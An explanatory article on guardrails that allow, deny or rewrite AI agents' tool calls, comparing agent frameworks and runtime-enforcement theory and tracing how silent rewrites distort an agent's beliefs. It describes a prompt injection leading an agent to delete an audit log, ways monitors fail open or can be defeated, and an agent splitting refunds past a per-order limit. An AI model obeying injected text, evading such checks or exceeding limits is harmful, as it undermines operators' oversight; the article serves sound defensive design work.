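# Allow, deny and modify decisions in tool-call guardrails, and the risks of rewriting an agent's arguments

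## What can a guardrail decide about a tool call?

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop, with access to tools. The model reads a task, proposes an action, reads the result and proposes the next action. It proposes each action by writing a *tool call*, a structured request that names a tool and gives its arguments. The program then runs the tool, which may query a database, send an email or pay out money. A *guardrail* is code or a second model, outside the agent, that decides what happens to a proposed tool call before it runs.

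Checking a tool call before it runs matters because many calls are hard to undo. *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) describes an agent asked to summarize customer feedback. The feedback contains a *prompt injection*, text written to make the agent act against its user's wishes, and the model responds with a database command that reads the user table and then deletes the audit log. Monitoring software would record that command only after the attempt. The paper says most agent software passes such a call to the tool with little or no check.

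### One call through the loop

Suppose an online shop runs a support agent that has a refund tool. Shop policy lets the agent refund at most 200 per order on its own authority. A customer writes that order 1182, which cost 450, arrived broken, and asks for the money back. The loop then runs like this:

1. The model writes refund(order 1182, amount 450). This is the *proposed call*.
2. The program stops at a *hook*, a point in the agent framework where a developer can have their own code run, and passes the tool's name and the arguments to the guardrail.
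3. The guardrail compares the call with the policy and returns a decision.
4. The refund tool runs or does not run. If it runs, the call that it in fact receives is the *executed call*.
5. The program adds the tool's result, or a refusal, to the *transcript*, the record of messages, calls and results that the model reads at its next step.

Anthropic documents the same sequence for its coding agent, Claude Code, using a guardrail against destructive shell commands. The model proposes `rm -rf /tmp/build`, which deletes a directory and its contents. Claude Code raises a PreToolUse event and applies two filters, which require that the tool is the shell and that the command matches `rm *`. A command such as `npm test` would fail the second filter, and the guardrail script would not run. `rm -rf /tmp/build` passes both, so Claude Code runs the script and gives it the call. The script finds `rm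 -rf` and prints "deny". Claude Code then blocks the command and shows the model the reason.

The check can be simple. AEGIS, built by Yuan and colleagues, first collects every text string in the arguments, down to 32 levels of nesting. It compares the strings with 22 patterns of known attacks, then tests the call against the operator's policies. In their measurements, this added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, while a model commonly takes a second or more to respond. AEGIS wrongly flagged 6 of 500 harmless calls, all of them database queries with an "or" in their conditions. It blocked all 48 attacks in the test suite. Yuan and colleagues drew that suite from documented techniques, however, and acknowledge that pattern rules may miss new variants.

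Some policies depend on more than the call itself. For example, a guardrail may have to stop an agent that has read confidential material from sending anything outside the company later in the session, even if that call would be harmless on its own. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) gives this example in its design for controlling agents inside companies. It identifies seven points in the agent's loop where a control could intervene, from forming a plan to sealing the audit record. Existing systems most often intervene when the call leaves for the tool. This is the last point at which a control can stop an action without having to undo anything, but Tallam argues that less information is available by then about what the agent meant to achieve.

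### Allow, deny and modify

Write the proposed call as c = (t, x), where t is the tool and x the arguments, and write E(c) for the executed call. The three basic decisions are then three functions of c:

- **Allow:** E(c) = c. The tool receives the call as the model wrote it.
- **Deny:** E(c) = ∅. No tool runs, and the model reads a refusal in place of a result.
- **Modify:** E(c) = (t, r(x)), where r is a rewriting function and r(x) differs from x. The tool runs with arguments that the guardrail chose.

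The shop's guardrail can respond to the refund call in three ways. If it allows the call, the tool refunds 450, which is over the limit. If it denies the call, the tool refunds nothing and the model receives a message that the refund did not go through. If it modifies the call, it lowers the amount to 200 and the tool refunds 200.

Modify is the only one of the three decisions under which a tool receives arguments that the model did not write. The formula also does not specify what the model reads afterwards. In a *silent rewrite*, nobody tells the model about the change; in a *disclosed rewrite*, the framework reports the change together with the tool's result. Tallam, whose definition also uses a rewriting function, means a silent rewrite, in which the agent gets the changed version back "as if it had been the original".

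### Asking a person, waiting, and trying again

Most frameworks add at least one decision to these, most commonly asking a human. Google's *Interface PolicyCheckResult*, part of its TypeScript agent development kit, has only three outcomes: allow, deny and confirm. OpenAI pauses the run until someone approves or rejects the call. AEGIS has a "pending" decision, which stops the agent from making any further tool or model calls while it waits for a reviewer. The software checks for the reviewer's verdict every two seconds for up to five minutes. In the refund case, a pending decision would send the request for the full 450 to a staff member with the authority to grant it.

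A person may take longer than five minutes to reply, or may not be at the terminal. For these cases, Anthropic's Claude Code has a "defer" decision, which ends the agent's turn and leaves the call pending in the transcript. The program that started Claude Code can then ask a person through its own interface and resume the session later. The hook runs again on the same call and can then allow it, with the person's answer placed in the arguments. Defer works only when Claude Code runs without an interactive terminal and the model has made a single call in that turn. Tallam uses "defer" to mean that a call waits until some condition holds, such as the end of a security check on the machine, and that the control decides again when a deadline passes.

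A guardrail can also cancel a call and send advice back to the model. Strands Agents' *Interventions*, the documentation of a control layer in an open-source agent framework, calls this decision "guide". In its example, the model tries to send an email with no subject, and the guardrail cancels the call and replies that all emails must have a subject line. Like deny, guide stops the tool from running. But Strands skips the remaining guardrails after a deny, whereas after a guide it runs them all and combines their feedback into one message.

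Other systems get a similar effect from an ordinary denial. In the Rust guardrail library documented in *Crate adk_guardrail*, the model receives a denial as the tool's result so that it can correct the call. OpenAI lets developers of tool guardrails either reject a call with a message or throw an error.

Guardrails differ in who receives the reason for a decision. Claude Code shows the model the reason for a denial and the user the reason for a question. GitHub's *Pre-tool use hook*, which documents the equivalent mechanism in its Copilot agent's software kit, describes both reasons as explanations for the user.

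A guardrail may also return nothing, or crash. If a Claude Code hook returns nothing, the call must still pass the normal permission checks, whereas in GitHub's kit an empty return value lets the tool run. If a Claude Code hook fails or times out, the call usually goes ahead unless the developer has set the hook to block on failure. In Strands, a guardrail error ends the whole run by default, but the developer can choose to treat it as approval or denial instead. For a guardrail that enforces a refund limit, this setting arguably matters as much as the limit itself, because a script with a mistyped path never checks the amount.

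### How current systems name their decisions

The comparison also includes OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that people reach through chat channels, and LiteLLM's *Tool Permission Guardrail*, which is part of a proxy that passes requests between applications and model providers. OpenClaw's *Tool call policy hooks* describes the controls that plugins can place on the assistant.

| System | Named decisions | How a guardrail changes the arguments |
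|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, by Anthropic | allow, deny, ask, defer | separate field, `updatedInput` |
| Strands Agents | proceed, deny, guide, confirm, transform | a decision of its own, transform |
| OpenClaw | block, require approval (each a separate field) | separate field, `params` |
| Copilot SDK, by GitHub | allow, deny, ask | separate field, `modifiedArgs` |
| LiteLLM | allow or deny for each tool; block or rewrite when a tool is not allowed | no argument change in the documented "rewrite" example |
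| Five-Plane architecture, by Tallam | pause, escalate, narrow, modify, defer, rollback | a decision of its own, modify |

Guardrails do not always use the same words for the same decisions, and LiteLLM's "rewrite" is the most misleading term here because it denies the tool call. In LiteLLM's example, a user asks for the weather in Tokyo and the policy forbids the weather tool. With "block", the application receives an error, while with "rewrite" it receives an ordinary reply in which the model explains that it cannot fetch live weather. No tool runs. LiteLLM's rules also match on the tool's name, so they could permit or forbid refunds but could not distinguish a refund of 450 from one of 200.

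"Narrow" has two meanings as well. In the Rust library, it means changing the arguments, and is an option alongside allow and deny. In Tallam, it means reducing the agent's permissions, so the call goes ahead with less access. Tallam's six terms don't include allow or deny, because Tallam treats allow as observing without intervening and deny as a pause that never ends. Rollback applies after an action has taken effect, so it is not a decision about a proposed call. Tallam claims that the six terms cover every decision such a control could need, but offers this as a structural argument rather than a proof. The working implementation covers only the core of the policy engine and has not been tested against a live agent.

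As the right-hand column shows, Strands and Tallam make modification a decision, like denial, while Claude Code, OpenClaw and the Copilot SDK put it in a field beside the decision. GitHub's own example adds a 30-second time limit to any shell command that lacks one and returns "allow". A hook that changes nothing also returns "allow". In Claude Code and the Copilot SDK, "allow" therefore covers both of the functions defined earlier, E(c) = c and E(c) = (t, r(x)), and only the extra field distinguishes them.

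Keeping changed arguments in a separate field from the decision lets a guardrail both change a call and decide whether it may run. In Claude Code, a hook can return changed arguments together with "ask", and the user then sees the changed version in the permission prompt. A Strands guardrail returns one action at a time, so a developer who wants to change a call and also have a person confirm it would need two guardrails. Strands' stated reason for using typed decisions is that when hooks edit a shared record of the call instead, the framework cannot tell a firm prohibition from a suggestion to try again, and one plugin can overwrite another's change unnoticed. Systems differ in how they combine several guardrails' decisions on one call.

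Frameworks also differ in how much a modification replaces and which tools it works on. Claude Code replaces the whole set of arguments with whatever the hook returns, so a hook that lowers a refund must return the order number along with the new amount. OpenClaw can rewrite the arguments of its own tools, but for tools native to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, it supports only blocking and observation and rejects rewrites. In Claude Code, a hook registered only for the shell tool also runs on commands that the model starts through a background tool called Monitor. The hook can deny these commands or have Claude Code ask the user about them, but any changes it makes to their arguments have no effect.

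## Why change a call instead of refusing it?

The case for rewriting a call is much stronger for some changes than for others. A guardrail returns a modified call whether it converts the text "150.00" to the number 150 or lowers a refund from 450 to 200. The conversion leaves the refund as the agent meant it, but the lower amount leaves the customer 250 short.

### Five kinds of rewrite

Developers can use rewrites for at least five purposes. The table orders them roughly by how far the executed call departs from what the agent requested. The calls are examples written for the shop's support agent.

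| Purpose | Proposed call | Executed call |
|---|---|---|
| Normalise the format | refund(order "#1182", amount "150.00") | refund(order 1182, amount 150) |
| Add a missing value | refund(order 1182, amount 150, key PAYMENTS_KEY) | refund(order 1182, amount 150, key *the secret itself*) |
| Redact or tokenise data | email(courier, "Collect order 1182, card 4929 1184 0032 7716") | email(courier, "Collect order 1182, card [removed]") |
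| Redirect the action | run_sql(database "live", "DELETE FROM old_orders") | run_sql(database "test copy", "DELETE FROM old_orders") |
| Reduce an amount or scope | refund(order 1182, amount 450) | refund(order 1182, amount 200) |

The mildest change is to normalise a call's format. *EvoX* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent runtime, the program that runs the model's loop, which checks each call against the format that the tool declares. The runtime looks for malformed calls and for calls written as ordinary text instead of in the proper structure. If it can recover a form that the tool accepts, it converts the arguments and runs the call. Otherwise it rejects the call or sends it back for the model to correct. The paper calls this "bounded normalization", meaning that the runtime may repair how the model expressed a call but should not guess what the model meant. The boundary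 is not always obvious. "#1182" has one plausible reading as an order number, but "1.500" means fifteen hundred in Germany and one and a half in Britain.

A guardrail can also fill in a value that the model should not have. In the table, the model writes only the name of a payment key, and the guardrail substitutes the key. If the tool doesn't return the key in its result, the key never enters the transcript, so an attacker who controls the model through a prompt injection cannot make it reveal the key. Claude Code handles access tokens for its own hooks in a similar way. A hook can send each call to a web service for checking, and its settings can name an environment variable that holds the access token. Claude Code inserts the token into the request header, and a list in the settings can limit which variables it may insert.

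Sometimes the missing value has to come from a person. If the agent calls ask_customer(question "Card or store credit?"), the guardrail can pass the question to the customer and then run ask_customer(question "Card or store credit?", answer "card"). Claude Code's defer decision allows this.

Redaction removes information from the call. The courier still learns which order to collect but no longer receives the card number. Tokenising replaces the number with a stand-in, such as "card-token-83", that a trusted system can convert back. A payment tool connected to that system could still charge the card, but the courier could not use the token. The effect of either change therefore depends on whether the recipient needed the value.

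Redirecting keeps the command the same but changes where it runs. The deletion in the table runs on a test copy, so the live shop keeps its old orders. Similarly, in a dry run, the tool reports what it would have done without doing it. In both cases the tool returns a plausible result even though the live data hasn't changed.

When a guardrail lowers an amount or narrows a scope, the call carries out only part of the request. The customer receives 200 of the 450 requested, or a command to delete a whole project folder deletes only its temporary files. The guardrail has then made a decision about the task itself, and it may have had very little information.

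### What a refusal costs

Even a correct denial causes delay, because the model has to read the refusal and write another call. This takes far longer than a pattern check like that of Yuan and colleagues. If the only fault was a "#" in front of an order number, the shop gains nothing from the extra turn.

A refusal may also end the task. Zhang and colleagues name premature termination as one way agents fail, and EvoX's standing instructions encourage the model to diagnose a failed call instead of giving up. EvoX can also cut off a run that keeps producing the same tool error. If a runtime with such a cutoff counted refusals as tool errors, repeating a denied call could end the whole task, including the parts that no policy forbade.

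A refusal also blocks the whole call when only one argument is wrong. The email to the courier has the right recipient and order number, and a denial discards both along with the card number. Tallam argues more generally that access-control software answers a yes-or-no question about a request, so it cannot express that a call should go ahead with different arguments or fewer permissions. Tallam counts this among five structural reasons why companies cannot simply extend their existing policy software to agents.

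The argument for changing a call is even stronger when the call needs a secret key. A model that isn't allowed to see the key can't supply it, no matter how many times the guardrail denies the call. Something outside the model has to add the key. That could be the tool instead of the guardrail, in which case the call's arguments never change.

The argument for rewriting a call is weakest when the rewrite reduces an amount. After a denial, the agent could offer the customer 200 now or pass the full claim to a member of staff who can approve 450. Rewriting the amount to 200 removes that choice. If the model isn't told about the change, it may also tell the customer that the full amount is on its way.

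There is little measured evidence that rewriting calls helps. Zhang and colleagues compared EvoX with five other agent runtimes on 691 combinations of task and model. EvoX completed 56.2% of them, about 3 percentage points above the average of the others, but Pi, a deliberately minimal loop, completed 55.9%, only about two fewer of the 691. EvoX's lead over the average was larger with two of the six models, at 10.7 points with GLM-5.3 and 7.9 points with Kimi K3, while Claude Code and Codex did best with their own makers' models. Normalisation may have helped some models a good deal, but EvoX's developers ran the comparison themselves, and the results don't separate the effect of normalisation from that of EvoX's recovery and reporting instructions.

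### Monitors that can only halt

Computer scientists were comparing these options well before anyone built agents on language models. They studied the *runtime monitor*, a component that sits between an untrusted program and the machine and intercepts each action before it takes effect. A guardrail is a runtime monitor for an agent's tool calls.

Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* gives the standard account of monitors whose only response to a violation is to halt the program. It models them as *security automata*. Each automaton has a set of states, a starting state and a rule that determines which state, if any, follows from the current state and the program's next action. If there is a next state, the monitor allows the action. Otherwise, it halts the program before the action runs.

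Tallam's example of the agent that has read confidential material needs only two states, "clean" and "exposed". Reading a confidential file moves the automaton from clean to exposed. If the automaton is in the clean state, sending a message outside the company leaves it there. In the exposed state, the rule has no entry for sending, so the monitor halts the agent when it tries to send a message. The decision depends on what the agent did earlier, even though the monitor stores only one fact about it.

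Schneider also showed, as Basin et al. (2012) summarise the result, that the policies a monitor of this kind can enforce are those that describe a *safety property*. For such a property, the sequence of actions is enough to tell whether a run complies, and once a sequence violates the policy, every continuation of it does too. The ban on sending after reading is a safety property because nothing the agent does afterwards can unsend the message.

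Many sensible rules are not safety properties. Suppose an agent that locks an order record must later unlock it. Until the agent unlocks the record, the run violates the rule, but its next action may fix that. Halting the agent at this point would make the violation permanent. There are also rules that no monitor can enforce by watching a single run. For example, a rule about information leaks may require comparing what the program does with what it would have done if the secret had been different.

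### Monitors that edit

Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003), in *Edit Automata*, gave monitors more to work with. A *suppression automaton* can drop a single action and let the program continue. An *insertion automaton* can add actions that the program did not take. An *edit automaton* can do both. Riganelli, Micucci and colleagues (2017), in *Verifying Policy Enforcers*, write its rule compactly as

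δ(q, a) = (q′, τ),

where q is the current state, a the action that the program wants to take, q′ the next state and τ the sequence of actions that the monitor lets out. If τ is just a, the monitor has allowed the action. If τ is empty, it has suppressed it. Their own example comes from Android, where an app should release the media player before it stops. When the app tries to stop without doing so, the monitor lets out two actions, "release" and then "stop".

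Modifying a tool call amounts to suppressing the proposed call and inserting another in its place. *On Runtime Enforcement via Suppressions* (Aceto, Cassar and colleagues, 2018) treats replacement as an operation in its own right. One of the paper's monitors moves a server's traffic from any port to a port j, which is a formal counterpart of redirecting a command to a sandbox. The monitor moves both the incoming requests and the server's answers, so the outside world sees a consistent exchange on a port that the server never used.

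When the rules do not cover an action, the automata of Ligatti and colleagues halt the program, while the monitor of Aceto and colleagues stops intervening and lets everything through from then on. Guardrail developers make the same choice when they decide what happens after a hook crashes.

#### Soundness and transparency

A monitor with this much freedom to edit could satisfy any policy by discarding everything the program does. Ligatti and colleagues therefore place two requirements on the monitor. M(σ) is the sequence the monitor outputs when the program tries to perform σ.

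- **Soundness:** P(M(σ)) holds for every σ. Whatever the program attempts, the outside world sees only behaviour that satisfies the policy.
- **Transparency:** if P(σ) holds, then M(σ) is equivalent to σ. The monitor does not change the meaning of a run that was already compliant.

The designer has to specify what counts as equivalent. Closing a file twice may be equivalent to closing it once, for example. If a shop declares order "#1182" equivalent to order 1182, normalising the format is transparent, but applying the same "#" rule to telephone extensions might not be. *Developing Theoretical Foundations for Runtime Enforcement* (Cassar, 2018) describes a transparent monitor more plainly as one that intervenes only when necessary.

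Neither requirement does much to limit what a guardrail can substitute for a forbidden action. Soundness requires only that the result be permitted, and transparency applies only to runs that were compliant from the start. A guardrail that changed the request for 450 into a refund of 1 would meet both requirements. So would one that refunded 200 on another customer's order, if the policy's only rule is the limit per order. Proving a guardrail sound and transparent therefore doesn't show that its rewrites serve the user.

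#### A four-action trace

Ligatti and colleagues use an example to show what editing adds. Each program acquires a resource (`aq`), uses it at most twice (`use`) and releases it (`rel`), so it always runs `aq; rel`, `aq; use; rel` or `aq; use; use; rel`. The operator has published a rule that allows two uses, but then finds that the system cannot handle the load and wants to limit each program to one. Every program must still release the resource.

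A suppression automaton for the new rule needs three states: "free", "held" for a resource that the program has acquired but not used, and "used". In the "used" state, it drops any further use, and it allows all other actions. The table compares how this automaton and a monitor that can only halt handle the four-action trace.

| Program attempts | State | Suppression automaton lets out | Halting monitor lets out |
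|---|---|---|---|
| aq | free | aq | aq |
| use | held | use | use |
| use | used | nothing | nothing, and halts the program |
| rel | used | rel | nothing, since the program has stopped |

The suppression automaton produces aq; use; rel, which satisfies the new rule. The halting monitor produces aq; use, which leaves the resource locked. Halting earlier would not help, because after the first use the program may be about to release the resource, and stopping it then would break a compliant run. A monitor that can only insert actions adds its own release at the second use and then halts the program.

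An agent's task can follow the same pattern. For example, the agent might lock an order, pay a refund, try to pay a second refund, and then unlock the order. Denying only the second payment gives the agent a chance to unlock the order, whereas ending the run leaves it locked. Most guardrails that "deny" are already stronger than Schneider's automata because they block one call and let the agent continue.

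#### How much more can editing enforce?

Ligatti and colleagues prove that an edit automaton can enforce any property if transparency is read loosely enough to let the monitor delay actions. The monitor holds back every action until the sequence so far satisfies the policy, then releases them together. In their example, a market requires customers to pay for the apples they take. The monitor holds back "take 3 apples" until the program also attempts "pay for 3 apples", then carries out both. Neither a suppression automaton nor an insertion automaton can enforce this rule.

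On the stricter reading, the monitor must output each action of a compliant run before it looks at the next. Ligatti and colleagues call this *precise enforcement* and consider it the usual requirement for interactive programs, which need an action to return a value before they can continue. They prove that, for programs that may take any action in any order, edit automata can precisely enforce exactly the safety properties, the same set that halting monitors can enforce. Edit automata can't enforce more because a monitor that has edited a forbidden sequence can no longer output a longer version of that sequence unchanged, even if the longer version is compliant.

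An agent with a broad set of tools fits the strict reading, because it can propose calls in any order and waits for results before deciding what to do next. In this model, the shop could enforce any policy by stopping the agent that it can enforce by rewriting calls. The difference is that rewriting lets a run that breaks the policy continue in an altered form instead of ending. Rewriting enforces more when something else restricts the agent's possible sequences, as in the example with the three fixed programs. A company that confines its agent to a set workflow is closer to that case.

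Edits can also conflict when several monitors act at once. Riganelli and colleagues analysed 25 monitors for Android apps. One of them releases the media player before an app stops, and another makes sure the app stops playback first. Each works correctly on its own, but if the release happens first, the player no longer accepts the call to stop playback and the app raises an error. Monitors that only halt a program when it breaks a safety property cannot conflict this way, because they leave its actions unchanged until one of them stops it.

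The proofs also assume that the monitor can see and change every relevant action. Ligatti and colleagues list several ways this assumption can fail. A monitor cannot insert an action that needs a password it doesn't have, so a guardrail that adds credentials must have access to them. A program that can alter the monitor's code can defeat it, which is a concern for coding agents that edit files. Anthropic lets administrators define hooks in managed settings, and user or project settings cannot turn these hooks off.

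A monitor may also be able to see an action without being able to change it. *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control* (Khoury and Hallé, 2015) builds on Basin et al.'s distinction between actions that a monitor can suppress or insert and actions that it can only observe. It arranges actions by how much control the monitor has over each. Agent frameworks also have different degrees of control, which can depend on a single line of configuration. For example, Claude Code's shell hooks can block commands from the Monitor tool, but can rewrite them only if the developer also names Monitor in the hook's matcher.

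### Monitors that handle results

Edit automata don't model the results of actions. The program sends an action to the monitor, the monitor outputs some sequence of actions, and the program produces its next action regardless. The market monitor depends on this because it holds back "take 3 apples" until the program pays. An agent reads the result of every call before it writes the next, so it would stall waiting for the result of "take 3 apples" and never reach the payment.

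In *A Theory of Runtime Enforcement, with Results*, Ligatti and Reddy (2010) point out that edit automata cannot even describe a program that reads an input and prints it, because what the program prints depends on what the first action returned. Their replacement, the *mandatory results automaton*, assumes that the program waits for a result after every action. The monitor receives actions from the program and results from the machine, and it can alter either.

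A run in this model is a sequence of four kinds of event. Write aᵢ when the monitor receives an action a from the program, and aₒ when it sends an action on to the machine. Write rᵢ when it receives a result from the machine, and rₒ when it returns a result to the program. Ligatti and Reddy use a file listing as an example. The program asks for a list of files with the command `ls`, and the monitor hides any file whose name marks it as hidden:

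lsᵢ ; lsₒ ; {foo.txt, .hidden}ᵢ ; {foo.txt}ₒ

The command reaches the machine unchanged, and the monitor edits only the answer. In another example, a program tries to shut the computer down, and the monitor sends the machine a confirmation window instead. The monitor lets the shutdown proceed if the user clicks OK, and returns an empty result to the program if the user cancels. This example from 2010 describes what current guardrails call an "ask" decision.

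Formally, the automaton has a set of states, a starting state and a rule that takes a state and an incoming event and returns a new state and one outgoing event. The refund guardrail fits the same form. Let it begin in a state called "idle", and let "cut(x)" be the state in which it has just lowered a refund from x:

- δ(idle, refund(order, x)) = (idle, refund(order, x)) if x ≤ 200
- δ(idle, refund(order, x)) = (cut(x), refund(order, 200)) if x > 200
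- δ(cut(x), r) = (idle, r with the note "lowered from x to the limit of 200")

In the idle state, the guardrail passes any result to the agent unchanged. For the broken order, the run is refund(1182, 450)ᵢ ; refund(1182, 200)ₒ ; {paid 200}ᵢ ; {paid 200, lowered from 450 to the limit of 200}ₒ. This is a disclosed rewrite, but it would be silent if the last rule returned r without the note. If the guardrail had answered refund(1182, 450)ᵢ with a refusal as the result and sent nothing to the payment tool, it would have denied the call. An edit automaton could describe the change from 450 to 200, but it could not distinguish the disclosed rewrite from the silent one, because they differ only in a result.

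Policies in this model can refer to what the monitor receives as well as what it sends. In the file-listing example, a run that ends just after the monitor has received `ls` violates the policy, and the monitor repairs the violation by passing the command on. Ligatti and Reddy can drop transparency as a separate requirement because the policy can specify which changes the monitor may or must make. They call a monitor *sound* if every run it produces satisfies the policy, and *complete* if it can produce every run that satisfies the policy. A shop could require disclosure in the same way, with a policy that rejects any run in which the guardrail lowers a refund and then returns a result that omits the change.

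*Program Monitoring in a Mandatory-results Model* (Reddy, 2009) shows that monitors of this kind can enforce all safety policies and some non-safety policies. The file-listing policy suggests that the gain comes from rules that oblige the monitor to respond. Such rules are not safety properties, because the monitor's next event can correct a violation. In other respects, mandatory results automata are weaker than edit automata. They cannot hold back one action while they wait for several more, though Ligatti and Reddy consider such unlimited waiting unrealistic for most real monitors.

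Agents don't fit the assumption perfectly either. Some models can propose several tool calls in one turn, before reading any results. A guardrail that receives the whole batch could compare the calls before letting any of them run, as the market monitor does with taking and paying. Ligatti and Reddy leave open a model between theirs and edit automata, and note that a monitor would need to know when the program is waiting and for which result. That information is easier to get in an agent framework, because the framework decides when to call the model again.

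### Shields in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward, and some of the actions it tries may be dangerous. A monitor called a *shield* sits between the program and its environment and prevents dangerous actions by replacing them.

The designer supplies a safety rule and a simplified model of how the environment can behave. For each situation, an algorithm then works out which actions leave the learner able to follow the rule from then on, whatever the environment does. Some shields let the learner choose only from those actions. Others let it propose any action and replace unsafe ones with safe ones, much as a guardrail does when it modifies a call.

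Suppose a warehouse cart is heading towards a shelf and has just enough room left to brake. Accelerating would not cause an immediate collision, so a monitor that checked only for collisions would allow it. The shield calculates that accelerating would make a collision unavoidable, so it brakes instead. Refusing the command without replacing it would not help, because a moving cart that receives no command keeps moving. Most tool calls are different. If a refund is refused, for example, the money stays with the shop.

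Shields also need a usable model of what can happen next. A designer can write one for a cart on a known floor, but writing one for an agent that runs arbitrary shell commands is much harder. Without such a model, a guardrail that substitutes a "safe" command has no comparable guarantee about what follows.

If the shield is active during training, the designer must decide which action gets the credit for the outcome. Say the cart proposes to accelerate, the shield makes it brake instead, and the cart then earns a reward for a safe delivery. A learner that records the reward under "accelerate" will propose accelerating more often. Recording it under "brake" avoids this, and the designer can also attach a penalty to the rejected proposal.

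## What does the agent believe after a silent rewrite?

A model's only record of its own actions is the transcript, which shows the call it wrote and the result that came back, but not the call the payment tool received. The model infers what happened from that call and result. After a silent rewrite, the result comes from a different call than the one the model wrote.

### A refund of 450 that pays 200

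The customer has asked for a refund of 450 on order 1182. This time the shop's guardrail enforces the limit of 200 by lowering the amount, and it doesn't report the change.

1. The model writes refund(order 1182, amount 450), and the framework adds the call to the transcript.
2. The guardrail finds that 450 is over the limit and replaces it with 200.
3. The payment tool receives refund(order 1182, amount 200), pays 200 and returns "refund issued".
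4. The framework adds "refund issued" to the transcript, directly after the call for 450.
5. The model reads both and tells the customer that the shop has refunded 450.

The model's reasoning in step 5 is sound. The transcript shows a call for 450 followed by "refund issued", exactly as it would if the tool had paid 450. The model infers the effect of the executed call E(c) from the proposed call c, which works whenever E(c) = c. Even a more capable model couldn't detect the rewrite from the transcript alone. It could look up the payment, but it has little reason to check a call that reported success.

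#### The wrong amount spreads

The agent often keeps acting on the wrong figure after it messages the customer. It may write "refunded in full" in the order notes, close the complaint and claim 450 from the courier that broke the goods. Each step is reasonable given the transcript, but it carries the error into a system whose users never saw the original call.

Three days later, the customer writes that only 200 has arrived. A new session of the agent reads the order notes, finds "refunded in full" and tells the customer to wait for the bank. The first session can't correct the mistake either. If the framework has since summarized the older part of that conversation, the summary probably also gives the amount as 450.

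#### The agent pays the difference

Suppose instead that the model checks the order before writing to the customer and finds 250 still to be refunded. It hasn't been told about the limit. A fault in the payment system would explain the shortfall, and the obvious remedy would be to refund the remaining 250.

| Proposed call | Executed call | Total refunded |
|---|---|---|
| refund(order 1182, amount 450) | refund(order 1182, amount 200) | 200 |
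| refund(order 1182, amount 250) | refund(order 1182, amount 200) | 400 |
| refund(order 1182, amount 50) | refund(order 1182, amount 50) | 450 |

The customer receives the full 450, although the policy allows 200 per order and no single payment exceeded 200. The refund guardrail written earlier as a mandatory results automaton would allow this, because it returns to its idle state after each payment and keeps no total. A guardrail that added up the refunds on each order would catch the second call and would have to deny it, because any further refund, however small, would exceed the limit.

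Denials don't make a per-call limit safe either. An agent that has read "the limit is 200 per order" could still split the refund into the same three payments, but it would know it was breaking a rule, which gives a well-behaved model a reason to stop. After a silent rewrite, a well-behaved model may be the most likely to pay the difference, because it is trying to give the customer what it promised.

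The wording of the tool's result affects which of these happens. "Refund issued" contains no amount, which makes the false report more likely. "Refunded 200 on order 1182" gives the correct amount but doesn't explain why it changed, so the model can report accurately but may still try to pay the missing 250.

### Three possible transcripts

Let x be the arguments the model wrote, y = r(x) the arguments the tool received, and R(y) the tool's result. A framework can then show the model one of three things:

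- **The original call:** (x, R(y)). The model reads its own arguments, followed by a result that came from different ones.
- **A substituted call:** (y, R(y)). The model reads the guardrail's arguments as if it had written them.
- **A disclosed rewrite:** (x, R(y), n), where the note n gives the change from x to y and, ideally, the reason.

The original call and the substituted call are both silent rewrites, but they lead to different mistakes.

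#### Keeping the original call

Anthropic's *Handle approvals and user input* documents a silent rewrite for developers who build agents on Claude Code's software kit. The developer supplies a function that receives a tool call, typically asks the user about it, and returns the answer. If the answer is "approve with changes", the model sees the result but "isn't told you changed anything". This implies that the original call stays in the transcript, although Anthropic doesn't say so explicitly.

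Anthropic's example replaces `/tmp` with `/tmp/sandbox` in shell commands, so that the agent works in a restricted folder. Suppose the agent uses a shell command to save a report as `/tmp/report.txt`. The shell writes the file to `/tmp/sandbox/report.txt` instead and prints nothing. The agent then tries to open `/tmp/report.txt` with its file-reading tool. The example doesn't rewrite that tool's arguments, so the agent gets an error saying that the file doesn't exist, even though the command succeeded. The agent may well repeat the command or look for a fault in it.

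Using only shell commands wouldn't fully solve this. Claude Code runs the developer's function only for tool calls that no permission rule or mode has already approved. If a rule approves commands that display files, those commands skip the function and read from the real `/tmp`, while commands that write files use the sandbox.

#### Substituting the rewritten call

Tallam's architecture also rewrites the call silently, but the agent reads the changed call as its own. In the refund example, the transcript would show a call for 200 followed by "refund issued". The model would correctly tell the customer that the shop had refunded 200, and any later sums would use the right figure.

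The substituted call can still conflict with the rest of the transcript. Models often write a sentence before a call, such as "I'll refund the full 450 now". If the next line shows a refund of 200, the model will probably treat this as its own mistake, apologise and pay the other 250. If the customer asks why they received only 200, the model can't give the real reason because the transcript doesn't show the refund limit. For the same reason, it will propose too much again for the next customer.

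Tallam's own example suits this design better. The model puts a sensitive identifier in a call, and the guardrail replaces it with a token. The model's later reasoning then uses the token, so it can repeat the token in later calls and recognise it in results. If the transcript kept the original call, the model would see an identifier in its request and an unfamiliar token in the answer, with nothing to connect them. But the substitution changes only that call. The model must have read the identifier in an earlier message, where it remains unless the guardrail edits that message too.

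Tallam also allows a guardrail to rewrite plans, search queries and responses. Silently rewriting a search query can mislead the agent even though the search changes nothing. Suppose the support agent searches for all of a customer's orders, but the guardrail limits the search to the last 90 days and it finds nothing. If the transcript shows the original call, the model tells the customer that they have never ordered from the shop. If it shows the substituted call, the model can see that the search covered only 90 days and can word its answer accordingly.

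#### Disclosing the change

With a disclosed rewrite, the transcript shows the call for 450, the result and a note that the guardrail lowered the amount to the limit of 200. The model can tell the customer what they received and why, and can ask staff about the other 250. Of the three transcripts, only this one lets the model compare both versions of the call and see directly if the guardrail changed the wrong thing.

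Disclosure corrects the model's belief, but only after the payment has gone out. The note may also arrive too late for other actions. An agent that proposes several calls in one turn could request the refund and send an email announcing a refund of 450 before the model has read the note. Denying the refund would also come too late to change that email.

The table compares the likely results for the refund, assuming that the tool returns only "refund issued".

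| | Original call | Substituted call | Disclosed rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount in the model's recorded call | 450 | 200 | 450, with a note that the tool received 200 |
| Next step | close the case, or pay the "missing" 250 if the order shows it | treat 200 as its own choice, or "correct" it | ask staff about the other 250 |
| Report to the customer | 450, which is false | 200, with no true reason | 200, with the reason |
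| Chance to correct itself | needs outside evidence, and may then misread the cause | needs a conflict with earlier text, and may then blame itself | has both versions and the cause |

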